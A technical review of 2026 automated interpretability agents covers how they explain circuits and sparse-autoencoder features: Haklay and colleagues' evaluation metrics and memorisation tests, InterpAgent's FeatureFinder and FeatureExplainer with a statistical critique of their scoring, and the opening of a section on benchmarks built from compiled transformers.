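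The researchers compared the agent's work with the human accounts in three ways. In the first two, GPT-5 read one of the agent's explanations and picked the human description that fit it best.

- *Component functionality accuracy* is the share of single components whose explanation the judge matches to the right human group.
- *Cluster functionality accuracy* applies the judge to the agent's description of a whole group. For each group, it is the share of members that belong to the human group the judge picked, and the final figure is the average over groups.
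- *Component assignment accuracy* ignores the descriptions and has no judge. A program pairs the agent's groups with the human ones in whichever way makes the most components agree, and reports the share that do.

Suppose a circuit has five heads. According to the human account, A, B and C are name movers, and D and E are S-inhibition heads. The agent groups A, B and D as "copies the recipient's name" and C and E as "steers attention away from the repeated name". The judge matches the first group to the name movers, which is right for two of its three members, and the second to the S-inhibition heads, which is right for one of two. Cluster functionality accuracy is (2/3 + 1/2) / 2 ≈ 0.58. Component assignment accuracy is 3/5 = 0.6, because A, B and E are in the right group.

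If the agent had described the first group as "detects repeated names", and the judge had matched it to the duplicate token heads, cluster functionality accuracy would fall to (0 + 1/2) / 2 = 0.25. Component assignment accuracy would still be 0.6, since the groups would be the same.

### The agent does no better than a single pass

Haklay and colleagues analysed each circuit three times and grouped the results of each analysis five times. The agent made 6,382 tool calls, averaging 14.2 calls and 4.5 rounds per component. Its explanations and groups usually matched the human ones closely but not completely.

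The researchers compared the agent with a one-shot system in which Claude doesn't choose the experiments. The harness runs all the tools on ten prompts, using randomly chosen prompts from the same task for patching. Claude then reads the output once and writes an explanation. This system performed about as well as the agent.

Part of the agreement with the human accounts comes from the setup, which helps both systems. The harness tells Claude which components belong to the circuit and at which position to study each one, and the grouping step treats each position separately. In GPT-2 Small's indirect object circuit, an agent that grouped heads only by position would get 10 of 18 heads right (56%) without running an experiment: the two previous token heads, the four induction heads and the four S-inhibition heads. In the greater-than circuit, one human group contains only attention heads and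 the other only MLP layers, so sorting components by type gives a perfect score.

Haklay and colleagues also argue that the measures don't capture what the agent does better. It tested whether a hypothesis held more widely by writing its own sentences, such as "The company and the client discussed terms. The company sent a proposal to". The one-shot system could not do this. But the measures only compare the final explanation with human descriptions, which mostly cover how a head behaves on the task's standard prompts. The agent would get no extra credit for finding that a head ignores companies, because the human description has no matching finding.

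The other possibility is that the extra experiments didn't improve the explanations. In FIND, GPT-4 identified hidden concepts as well from ten good examples as it did when it could also run its own tests, and the one-shot system here starts with similarly good evidence. The accuracy scores don't show which possibility is correct, but examining the research itself might. Bai and colleagues tried this by rerunning an agent's code.

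### Some published labels are doubtful

When the agent disagrees with a human label, the label may be wrong. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) studied the indirect object circuit in Pythia-160M, where head 2.6 is labeled a "previous token head". The agent's experiments did not consistently show this head attending to the previous token, so Haklay and colleagues tested it on 150 texts from the Pile, a large collection of training text. The head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of them.

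Both results may be correct. Tigges and colleagues score a previous token head by its average attention to the preceding token. A head that gave that token a weight of 0.9 in 42% of texts and 0.1 in the rest would average 0.44, which could be high compared with other heads, even though another token usually received more attention. The head may also be more consistent on indirect object sentences, which the label is about, than on the ordinary writing in the Pile texts. The test does show that "previous token head" is a poor description of the head in general.

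Entity tracking has a larger version of the same problem. Each prompt lists which item is in which box and ends with an unfinished sentence about one box, such as "Box F contains the". The published account, which four of the new paper's authors helped write, labels 40 heads as "value fetchers" that find the right item and copy it to the output. Haklay and colleagues ran three tests on each head with 500 prompts. The table shows four of these heads.

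| Head | Attends most to the correct item | Logit lens ranks a wrong item first | Patching makes the correct item more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15.5 | 90% | 0% | 15% |
| 18.3 | 89% | 2% | 4% |
| 24.5 | 17% | 66% | 18% |
| 14.13 | 2% | 0% | 11% |

Heads 15.5 and 18.3 fit the label on the first two tests. Head 24.5 usually attends to something else and often promotes a wrong item, while head 14.13 almost never gives the correct item the most attention. Only 12 of the 40 heads gave the correct item the most attention in more than half of the prompts. The patching test is the most favourable to the human label, but it is weak support. Patching raised the correct item's probability in at most 18% of cases for any head, and a head that does nothing would also get a low figure.

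Researchers have also revised their understanding of GPT-2 Small's indirect object circuit. Wang and colleagues guessed that the negative name movers hedge the model's predictions to avoid a high loss when it is wrong. According to *Copy Suppression* (2023), both heads have a more general role, lowering the score of a word that the model is about to repeat from earlier in the text. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026), Franco, Rohr and colleagues traced the circuit separately for each prompt and found distinct versions of it. The version depended heavily on the order of the names in GPT-2, and on smaller changes of wording in Pythia. A single label per head omits these differences, so an agent that noticed them could lose points.

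### Claude already knew the answer

Haklay and colleagues also asked Claude Opus 4.1 what it knew about the indirect object circuit, giving it only the circuit's name and one example sentence, with no tools or web access. Claude named the original paper and put at least 16 of the 18 heads in the right groups. It also made mistakes, such as adding heads 1.4 and 2.2 to the duplicate token group.

GPT-5, the judge, also recalled the circuit, though less accurately. It credited the work to Anthropic and described two duplicate token heads as previous token heads. Its recall could also matter, because the agent's summary for head 9.9 begins with the layer and head numbers. If the judge saw those numbers, it might recognise the head without relying on the description.

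This memory was hard to see in the agent's work. Claude never said it recognised the task, and most of its explanations used different terms from the original paper's. One exception was the one-shot system's description of head 9.9 as implementing a "name mover" pattern. Both systems also made mistakes on a circuit that Claude could recite, so an imperfect score doesn't rule out memorisation. Bai and colleagues also suspected memorisation in their own agent's work on this circuit.

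Claude could also guess the answer on a task it didn't recognise. Asked repeatedly about entity tracking, it always replied that it did not know of such a circuit. It then reasoned that some heads would link each item to its box, others would locate the box in the question, and late heads would copy the item to the output, which resembles the published account. It guessed that the late heads were in layers 8 to 11, whereas the value fetchers are in layers 14 to 29, but the agent doesn't need to guess the location because the harness supplies it.

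Only a few circuits are well studied, and their explanations draw on a small set of ideas, such as copying, detecting repeats and suppressing a wrong answer. A capable model can therefore score well without learning much from its experiments. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, left indirect object identification out of their benchmark for this reason.

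### Shuffling the evidence

To find out how much Claude relied on its experiments, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the results before Claude saw them. They shuffled the numbers in each tool's output and mixed the shuffled version with the real one:

result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

Claude receives the real results at α = 0 and only shuffled numbers at α = 1. The researchers tested both systems on the indirect object task at α = 0, α = 1 and five values from 0.5 to 0.9, three times each. Component functionality accuracy hardly changed up to α = 0.7, then dropped sharply for both systems.

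The drop in accuracy at α = 1 shows that the experiments influenced Claude's answers, because accuracy should have stayed high if Claude had only been reciting the published account. The flat part of the curve is harder to interpret, because replacing more than half of the evidence with noise barely changed accuracy.

One reading is that Claude was partly relying on memory, so it needed only a hint from the data. The other is that the real pattern was still visible through the noise. An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a head's real attention weights are 0.80 on "Mary", 0.10 on "John", and 0.05 each on "store" and "gave", and that the shuffle moves the 0.80 to "store" and leaves "Mary" with 0.05:

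| Token | Real | Shuffled | Shown at α = 0.5 | Shown at α = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.425 | 0.275 |
| John | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.065 |
| store | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.425 | 0.575 |
| gave | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.075 | 0.085 |

At α = 0.7, "store" looks most important in this prompt. But if each prompt is shuffled separately, the false peak will land on a different word each time, while the recipient's name will always keep a weight of at least 0.24, so someone comparing ten prompts could still find the pattern. The logit lens may be even easier to read. A shuffle across the whole vocabulary would usually move its peak to an unrelated word, leaving the correct name as the only plausible one near the top of the list.

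The sharp drop above 0.7 doesn't settle the question either. Claude's instructions tell it to base its conclusions only on experimental results, so it may set aside an answer it remembers when the results clearly contradict it. Haklay and colleagues ran the test only on the indirect object task, the one they knew Claude had memorised. Running it on a circuit Claude could not have memorised would help. If accuracy again stayed flat up to 0.7, recovering the pattern from noisy data would be enough to explain the result.

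### Swapping the weights of two heads

Haklay and colleagues then proposed a measure that needs no human explanation. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's predictions. Each head has two sets of weights to exchange. The *KQ circuit* determines which tokens the head attends to, and the *OV circuit* determines what it writes to the residual stream. Both matter when comparing a name mover with a negative name mover. They attend to the same names, so exchanging their KQ circuits should change little, but they write opposite things, so exchanging their OV circuits should change a lot.

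For each pair of heads, the program makes the two exchanges separately and compares the model's next-token probabilities before and after. It measures the change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical. For probabilities P and Q, with M as their average:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M)

The distance between heads h₁ and h₂ is the average of the square roots for the two exchanges:

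dist(h₁, h₂) = ½ (√JSD_KQ(h₁, h₂) + √JSD_OV(h₁, h₂))

Suppose the model assigns probability 0.9 to "Mary" and 0.1 to "John", and exchanging the OV circuits changes both to 0.5. The average of the two distributions, M, is then 0.7 and 0.3, the JSD is about 0.10 (with natural logarithms), and its square root is 0.32. If exchanging the KQ circuits changes nothing, the distance is ½ (0 + 0.32) = 0.16. Haklay and colleagues measured these distances on 40 prompts per task. In GPT-2 Small, name mover 10.0 was closer to the other name movers than to heads from other groups.

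They used the distances to rate a whole grouping with the *silhouette score*. For each head, a is its average distance to the other heads in its group, and b is its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group:

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

With a = 0.16 and b = 0.32, the score is 0.5. A grouping's score is the average over its heads. It is near 1 when the groups are tight and well separated, near 0 when they overlap, and negative when heads tend to be closer to another group than to their own. The table gives the scores for random groups, the human experts' groups, and the two systems' groups, with the average over runs first and the best run second.

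| Task | Random | Experts | Agent, average / best | One-shot, average / best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 / 0.12 | −0.08 / 0.21 |
| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 / 0.15 | 0.00 / 0.09 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 / 0.30 | 0.00 / 0.30 |
| Colored objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 / 0.05 | 0.02 / 0.06 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 / −0.09 | −0.09 / −0.08 |

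The greater-than circuit is missing, probably because the method covers only attention heads and all eight of its heads are in one human-defined group, leaving no second group for comparison.

Both systems did better than random grouping on every task, but their average scores were close to zero, and neither was consistently ahead. The experts' groups scored higher than either system's average on four of the five tasks and tied with the one-shot system on the fifth, colored objects. But the highest expert score was only 0.21, so either the heads in these circuits don't fall into sharply separate groups, or the distance doesn't capture their functions well.

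The silhouette score could still help a researcher choose among several runs of an agent when no human answer exists. On four of the five tasks, groupings with a higher score tended to agree better with the experts' groups (rank correlations from 0.32 to 0.74). On the Pythia circuit, the correlation was close to zero (0.03).

Haklay and colleagues present the measure as a proof of concept that leaves several of their own objections unanswered. It scores only how the heads are grouped, not the explanations or how the agent reached its answer, so an agent could group the heads perfectly, describe every group wrongly, and still score highly. It also doesn't prevent memorisation, because an agent that recited the published groups for GPT-2 Small would score 0.21, more than the real agent's best run.

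The distance can also be misleading. Exchanging two heads that barely affect the output changes little, so they will look similar even if they do different things. Two heads in different layers may do the same job but require input in different forms, so exchanging their weights could disrupt the model and make them look unrelated.

Researchers still use published human analyses of circuits as reference answers. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026), a paper on methods for locating circuits, uses the analyses of indirect object identification, greater-than and acronyms in this way, but also tests the methods on ten models whose computations are known in advance.

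## May 2026: an agent that finds features as well as explaining them

Haklay and colleagues gave their agent a list of heads to explain, and SAGE starts from a feature's number. But a researcher often has only a question, such as which features respond to Spanish, and a dictionary of thousands of features. In May 2026, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando released InterpAgent, which proposes features related to a topic the user names and then tests explanations of them.

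Finding a feature is a problem of its own. Searching existing labels fails when the label is wrong. One feature that turned out to involve informal French, for example, had a label about technology and troubleshooting. Looking at what activates on one Spanish sentence doesn't help much either, because the sentence also activates features for its subject, grammar and punctuation. The right feature has to activate on Spanish text in general and much less on other text, so the search needs many prompts of both kinds. (Tan and colleagues later built SAEScientist-Bench to test agents on this kind of search.)

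### A supervisor and two sub-agents

InterpAgent consists of a supervisor and two sub-agents, each a language model with its own instructions. The supervisor reads the request and passes it to FeatureFinder, which searches for features, or to FeatureExplainer, which explains one. Users can run either sub-agent alone.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando give three reasons for this design. An agent that only explains features can't start without a feature number. A single agent doing both jobs would have to keep all the evidence from the search in its context (the text it can take into account at once), and its explanations would get worse as the context grew. Separate parts also make a run easier to inspect and let researchers upgrade one part without changing the other.

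The first reason justifies adding a search step but not a second agent, since a single agent could call the search as a tool. The second is plausible, but the paper doesn't compare the two agents with a single one. FeatureFinder also makes few decisions. One of its tools sets up the files, the other runs the entire search, and its instructions forbid extra steps. It therefore mainly starts a fixed statistical program, and FeatureExplainer forms and tests most of the hypotheses.

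### How FeatureFinder searches

The user supplies prompts sorted into groups, such as 500 prompts in each of several languages. FeatureFinder then takes these steps:

1. It runs every prompt through the target model and its SAE and builds an *activation matrix*, with one row per prompt and one column per feature. Each entry summarises a feature's activation over the prompt's tokens.
2. It rescales each row, so that prompts with high overall activation don't dominate, and takes logarithms, which shrink the few very large values.
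3. Principal component analysis (PCA) compresses each row to at most 200 numbers that keep as much of the variation as possible.
4. It links each prompt to the 15 most similar prompts, which gives a *nearest-neighbour graph*.
5. A community-detection algorithm called Leiden divides the graph into clusters with many links inside them and few between them.
6. For each group and feature, a *rank-sum test* checks whether the feature is more active on the group's prompts than on the others. A correction then limits false discoveries.
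7. It drops features whose difference between groups is reliable but small, and ranks the rest.
8. A language model judges whether each remaining candidate is specific and relevant to the topic.

The rank-sum test compares the order of the activations instead of their sizes, so one huge value can't decide the result. Suppose a feature's activations are 9, 7, 6 and 2 on four Spanish prompts and 3, 1, 0 and 0 on four non-Spanish prompts. The Spanish prompt has the higher activation in 15 of the 16 pairs of one Spanish and one non-Spanish prompt. If the feature had nothing to do with Spanish, all 70 ways to divide the eight values into two groups of four would be equally likely. Only 2 of them favour Spanish at least this strongly, so p ≈ 0.03.

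That is weak evidence when the program tests a whole dictionary. With 16,384 features and a threshold of 0.05, about 820 irrelevant features would pass by luck. FeatureFinder uses the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which makes the threshold stricter to limit the expected share of false discoveries among the features it keeps. It sets this limit at 0.1%.

With hundreds of prompts per group, even a tiny difference can pass the test, so step 7 also uses an effect size, Cohen's d. This is the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread within the groups:

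d = (mean of group − mean of others) / pooled standard deviation

In the example, d = (6 − 1) / 2.3 ≈ 2.2. FeatureFinder requires a minimum ratio between the average activations and a d above 0.3, which is a small effect on the paper's scale.

The role of the clusters in step 5 is unclear. The formula for the rank-sum test uses the groups the user supplied, while the appendix refers to markers for each cluster. If the user's groups define the test, the search doesn't need the clusters. The clusters also matched the languages only partly. On an index where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance, they scored 0.315 for 20 languages with 500 prompts each, compared with 0.130 and 0.118 for two standard clustering methods. With 17 languages and 200 prompts each, the default settings produced 271 clusters and scored 0.024. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando attribute the drop to the smaller amount of data.

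### What the search found

The judge in step 8 rejected nearly every candidate. In the main test, FeatureFinder looked for features of five language families at layer 0:

| Language family | Kept by the judge | Candidates after the statistical tests | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semitic | 6 | 3,394 | 0.2% |
| Romance | 18 | 2,453 | 0.7% |
| East Asian | 7 | 1,182 | 0.6% |
| Germanic | 30 | 753 | 4.0% |
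| Slavic | 8 | 571 | 1.4% |

Overall, 69 of 8,353 candidates remained, so the judge does most of the selecting. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando made the first stage permissive on purpose. The statistical tests show only that a feature is more active on, say, Arabic and Hebrew prompts than on the rest. A feature for a topic or punctuation mark that happens to be common in those prompts would pass them too. The judge may also have rejected good features, and the paper has no human check of the rejected ones.

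The same program, run on layers 0, 8 and 11, found four features for mathematics, five for Python code and four for harmful content. The harmful-content features were at layers 8 and 11, and the mathematics and code features were at layers 0 and 8.

As validation, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando show that the selected features were significantly more active on prompts from their category than on random ones (p < 10⁻⁴). FeatureFinder had selected the features for this property, so the result adds little unless the prompts are new. FeatureFinder also needs groups of prompts, so the user has to know what to look for. Finding features without such labels remains future work.

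### FeatureExplainer and its seven metrics

FeatureExplainer starts with one or more hypotheses, which can come from the user, an existing label or the feature's top activating examples. For each hypothesis, it writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, and runs them through the target model. It then scores the hypothesis on seven metrics:

| Metric | How it works |
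|---|---|
| Detection | A language model uses the hypothesis to pick out the activating examples among five activating and five inactive ones |
| Fuzzing | A language model judges whether highlighted tokens are the ones the hypothesis describes |
| "Surprisal" | A language model rates how well each example fits the hypothesis, and the score compares the average ratings of activating and inactive examples |
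| Embedding | The same comparison, using a numerical measure of similarity in meaning |
| p-value | A t-test of whether activations are higher on the activating examples |
| Cohen's d | The size of that difference |
| Judge | A language model rates the hypothesis from 0 to 10 against up to ten top examples |

The hypotheses are ordered by their average rank across the seven metrics. The agent then revises them based on their weakest metrics. For instance, a poor detection score suggests that a hypothesis is too broad. New hypotheses must differ from earlier ones in both meaning and structure.

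The loop stops when the top hypothesis stays the same, its average rank improves by less than 0.5, and new negative prompts reveal no more counterexamples. The published instructions for FeatureExplainer contain a different rule, which stops the loop at 80% accuracy and 85% confidence or after three rounds.

At the end, the agent flags a feature as polysemantic if at least two hypotheses with different meanings have strong support and neither matches or beats the other on every metric. It then reports all of them. This rule is weak because part of the support is a rank, and a hypothesis can rank above the others without being good. The flag therefore depends on a separate minimum coherence score to exclude features that no hypothesis fits.

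The ranking also counts some evidence twice, since the p-value and Cohen's d both measure the same gap in activations. Detection is easy to satisfy too. A hypothesis vague enough to fit all five activating examples and all five inactive ones gets an F1 score of 0.67, but its balanced accuracy, the metric Delphi uses, would be only 0.50.

### A fuzzing score that rewards vague labels

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando adapted the fuzzing metric from Delphi, but their version measures something different. The original metric, by Paulo and colleagues, mixes correct and incorrect markings. FeatureExplainer highlights one or two random tokens in each of up to five activating examples and counts how often the scorer accepts them, with no examples that are deliberately marked correctly.

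A good label should therefore score badly. For example, the feature for the ending of "can't" described earlier might activate on one token in a 20-token sentence. A single random highlight falls on that token 5% of the time, so a scorer that applies the correct label properly will reject almost every example, while the label "English text" would get a perfect score.

FeatureExplainer's surprisal metric also has little in common with Delphi's original. It compares ratings, whereas Delphi's measures whether a label helps a language model predict the text of activating passages. Scores from the two systems can't be compared, even when the metrics have the same name.

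### Informal French, and code or science

Feature 9004 at layer 0 is the paper's example of a successful refinement. Its one-shot label described expressions of knowledge and understanding about technology and troubleshooting, but omitted that the top examples were in informal French. All four refined labels included this, and the agent judged the feature to have a single meaning.

| Hypothesis | Detection | Fuzzing | "Surprisal" | Embedding | Judge | p-value | d | Average rank |
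|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refined 2: informal French in technology, troubleshooting and online communication | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.40 | < 0.001 | 2.53 | 1.92 |
| Refined 1: colloquial French in discussions of technology and troubleshooting | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.60 | < 0.001 | 2.24 | 2.28 |
| Refined 4: informal French about technology | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.026 | 1.39 | 3.21 |
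| Refined 3: informal French about technology and troubleshooting | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.879 | −0.72 | 3.50 |
| One-shot: knowledge and understanding, especially of technology | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 4.07 |

The refinement added French, which the original label had missed, but the order of the refined versions is much less informative. Recalculating the ranks without the faulty fuzzing metric leaves the first two tied at 2.08. The third and fourth versions make nearly the same claim, yet their effect sizes are −0.72 and 1.39. A negative value means that the prompts meant to activate the feature activated it less than the controls did. Differences this large between near-identical hypotheses suggest that the scores depend heavily on which prompts the agent used.

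All five hypotheses also mention technology, which the refined versions may have kept from the original label. Informal French text about cooking would be an obvious test of whether the topic matters.

The agent flagged feature 12773 at layer 4 as polysemantic and did not settle on one explanation. "Coding snippets and equations", a hypothesis from FeatureFinder, ranked first with an average of 2.29. The one-shot label, about terms from medical research, ranked second with 2.57. Refined versions ranked third to sixth, becoming more complicated without improving. One combined pharmacology, geometry, English compound words and Spanish word endings.

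That may be right, but the evidence for the two meanings is uneven. The code hypothesis separated activating from inactive examples very clearly (d = 13.07), while the medical one separated them much less clearly (d = 0.99, p = 0.064). The medical label ranked high partly because of two ratings by a language model. The feature might have two meanings, or one broader meaning, such as technical text, that was not among the hypotheses. Testing it on technical text that is neither code nor medicine, such as an engineering manual, would help distinguish these possibilities.

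FeatureExplainer can also steer the target model to see what a feature causes, but by default the ranking doesn't use the result. The agent described feature 11826 as Spanish or Hispanic language and culture. Steering with it changed the continuation of "Hello, my name is" from Michael at the University of Iowa to Carlos at the University of Costa Rica. When asked for a holiday destination, the instruction-tuned version of the model recommended "España" instead of Italy with the same steering. In a safety audit, the system also found a direction that appears to contribute to the model's refusal of one kind of harmful request.

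### Do the refined labels win?

The paper's main evidence for refinement comes from a test in which a backbone wrote a one-shot label for each feature and then refined it for up to four rounds. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando ranked all the labels using the seven metrics and counted how often any refined version came first. This happened for 63.5% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79.2% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83.3% with Claude 4 Sonnet. They conclude that refinement consistently outperforms the one-shot label.

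A simple calculation, which the paper does not include, makes these figures much less impressive. One baseline competes with four refined versions. If all five were equally good and luck decided the order, each would come first 20% of the time, so a refined version would win 80% of the time. Two of the three results are close to 80%, and the third is well below it. The per-round results show how the wins are spread:

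| Backbone and layer | Features | One-shot | Refined 1 | Refined 2 | Refined 3 | Refined 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five equal labels | – | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, layer 17 | 60 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 21.7% | 21.7% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, layer 17 | 200 | 20.5% | 24.5% | 17.5% | 17.5% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, layer 13 | 100 | 21.0% | 27.0% | 18.0% | 21.0% | 13.0% |
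| GPT-4o mini, layer 17 | 100 | 34.0% | 6.0% | 18.0% | 19.0% | 23.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, layer 13 | 1,500 | 39.1% | 9.1% | 17.6% | 16.2% | 18.1% |

With Claude, the one-shot label won on 10 of 60 features, where chance would give about 12. With Gemini, it won on 62 of 300, where chance would give 60, and the four refined versions won on 76, 53, 56 and 53. If all five labels were equally likely to win, a split at least as uneven as Gemini's would occur about 18% of the time (chi-squared test, p ≈ 0.18). With GPT-4o mini, the one-shot label won far more often than any single refined version.

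The table also contradicts the paper's remark that the gains tend to appear in the first one or two rounds, except in Gemini's case. With GPT-4o mini, the first refinement was the least successful label, and with Claude the fourth won most often.

The 80% figure assumes that the five labels' scores vary independently. If the refined labels were so alike that they always scored the same, they would count as one label, and an equally good baseline would win about half the time. The results for Claude and Gemini would then be evidence of a real improvement. The French feature is evidence against this, since its near-identical labels got very different scores, but it is only one feature. A cleaner test would compare the one-shot label with a single refined label on new prompts, where the refined label would win 50% of the time by luck.

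Refinement may still help on particular features, as it did with the French one. The win rates don't show how often this happens.

### The same model writes and judges

In this contest, the same model wrote the hypotheses and supplied the judgements for the four of seven metrics that rely on a language model. A model may prefer its own wording or repeat its own mistakes when judging. Liu and colleagues tested for this problem in DAFI, the agent that labels both a feature's input and its output. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote and scored the labels, then GPT-5.6 Sol scored them again from the same evidence without seeing the first scores. The two models agreed on whether a label passed for 87.1% of output labels and 80.4% of explanations connecting input to output. Two researchers also rated 40 of these explanations without seeing the scores, and their ratings correlated with DAFI's at 0.81 and 0.78.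 InterpAgent's paper has no comparable check of its label scores.

InterpAgent's loop is cheap compared with other agents. With GPT-4o mini, it used about 17,000 tokens and $0.006 per feature, compared with 727 tokens and $0.0002 for a one-shot label, so a layer of 16,384 features would cost about $100. But one-shot labels won most often when GPT-4o mini was the backbone.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando estimate that GPT-5.4 costs $0.124 per feature. The same method gives $0.002 for GPT-4o mini, less than a third of the measured cost. If the GPT-5.4 estimate is off by the same factor, the model would cost about $0.40 per feature, or roughly $6,700 for the layer. This is close to the low end of the cost range for Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent.

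### Neurons in weight-sparse transformers

FeatureFinder only needs a table of activations, so it can also search neurons directly, without an SAE. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando tried this on a model from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025). For that paper, an OpenAI team trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron has few connections and is less likely to mix unrelated concepts. The circuits for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with the same loss, but weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computing than ordinary models of similar ability.

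The test model has 12 layers with 4,096 MLP neurons each. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando wrote 100 prompts for each of 16 kinds of Python syntax, such as import statements, comments and strings in single or double quotes. FeatureFinder found marker neurons for all 16, often with effect sizes ten times those of SAE features. FeatureExplainer then wrote and tested a hypothesis for the top neuron in each of 14 categories. The hypotheses predicted whether a prompt would activate the neuron with 75% accuracy on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was 100% for try/except blocks and 69% for class definitions, and the hypotheses for two of the 14 neurons did no better than chance.

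The search also found two neurons, 863 for double quotes and 2790 for single quotes, in a circuit Gao and colleagues had traced by hand. This circuit closes a string with the same kind of quote that opened it. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando count four neurons in it and say they recovered two. This probably understates their result, because Gao and colleagues describe only two MLP neurons, and the other two numbers, 985 and 460, appear in their diagram as channels of the residual stream. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) also name 863 and 2790 as the circuit's two quote detectors in a later paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. FeatureFinder therefore seems to have found both.

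The claim about speed is weaker. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando compare FeatureFinder's time of under two minutes with about one researcher-day for the manual analysis. But in that day, Gao and colleagues worked out how the parts of a circuit fit together, removed unnecessary parts and checked their descriptions with activation patching. FeatureFinder received prompts already sorted into single and double quotes, and returned neurons that distinguish the two groups. It did not find the attention head that carries the quote type to the end of the string, or show that the model uses the neurons to close the string.

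Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also tested how well automatic explanations of this model hold up on new text. They studied single weights instead of neurons. For each weight, they found the tokens where ablating it changed the model's predictions most, and a language model wrote up to 100 short Python functions to describe those tokens. One function returned "true" at the words "import" and "from". A function passed if restoring the weight only where the function was true recovered most of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovered little. The program kept the best function for each weight.

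On the text used to write and choose the functions, 37.3% of the sampled non-zero weights had a function that passed. The figure was 35.3% on one new piece of text and 15.0% under a stricter test, which required the average score over ten new pieces of text to reliably meet the threshold. In Pythia-70M, an ordinary dense model, the figure fell from 12.0% to 0.4%. InterpAgent's contest also picks the best of several candidates, but it has no such test on new text.

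## June 2026: explaining circuits whose answers are known

Haklay and colleagues had compared their agent with human accounts of circuits, but some of those accounts were doubtful, and Claude could partly recite the circuits from memory. In June 2026, Khan and colleagues tried to avoid both problems by testing agents on small transformers that researchers had trained to follow a known program, so a correct explanation of each part existed before the agent started. Their benchmark is AgenticInterpBench, and their agent is HyVE, short for "Hypothesize, Validate, Explain". Like Haklay and colleagues' agent, HyVE starts with a list of a circuit's components and works out what each one does. It doesn't search for circuits.

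### Turning a program into a transformer

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. *Elementwise* operations change each position of a sequence separately, as an MLP layer does. A *select* operation chooses which positions each position reads from, and an *aggregate* operation averages the values at those positions. Together, they act as an attention head.

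Khan and colleagues' running example is a program that computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". For the input "x a c x", its three lines give these results:

| Line of the program | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| is_x = (tokens == "x") | Marks each "x" with a 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| prevs = select(indices, indices, <=) | Selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones | Position 1; positions 1–2; positions 1–3; positions 1–4 |
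| frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x) | Averages the marks over the selected positions | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that translates RASP programs into transformer weights. For the running fraction, it turns the first line into an MLP layer and the other two into an attention head. Unlike a trained transformer, a compiled one has mostly zero weights and stores each variable in its own place in the residual stream, so an agent could read "is_x" off a single number. Lindner and colleagues advise treating success on compiled models as a minimum requirement for an interpretability tool.

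Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore used gradient descent to train new transformers that follow the compiled ones. A new transformer has up to four attention heads per layer. The researchers match each MLP layer in the compiled circuit to the MLP layer at the same depth, and each head to a randomly chosen head in the same layer. Training then penalises three kinds of error:

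- The new model gives a wrong answer on ordinary input.
- The researchers patch the same activation, from the same second input, into both models, and the two models give different answers.
- The researchers patch a part outside the circuit, and the new model's answer changes.

Suppose the first input is "x a c x" and the second is "a a x x". In the compiled model, patching the output of the MLP layer replaces the marks 1, 0, 0, 1 with 0, 0, 1, 1, which changes the answer from 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 to 0, 0, 1/3, 1/2. The new model has to give the same changed answer when its MLP layer receives the same patch. When the patch goes into a head outside the circuit, the answer has to stay the same as it was without the patch. Gupta and colleagues added this second requirement to an existing training method because, without it, parts of the model outside the circuit did some of the computation.

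They trained their 16 main models until the patched outputs were always correct on held-out data. The trained weights are also distributed much more like an ordinary transformer's than the compiled weights are.

This gives a known answer, with some limits. A part outside the circuit can still add a constant to the output, so setting that part to zero can change the model's answer even though replacing it with its average does not. The training fixes what each part outputs, but not how the part computes it. The models are also very small and do only one task each, so Gupta and colleagues warn that results on them may not carry over to larger models.

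### What an agent can still guess

A backbone can't learn which head does what from a famous paper, because the random matching determines it. In the compiled running-fraction model, the averaging is in head 0 of its layer, and in the retrained model it is in head 2. The matching is online along with the models, so a backbone could have seen it in training, but it would be much harder to recall than the indirect object circuit.

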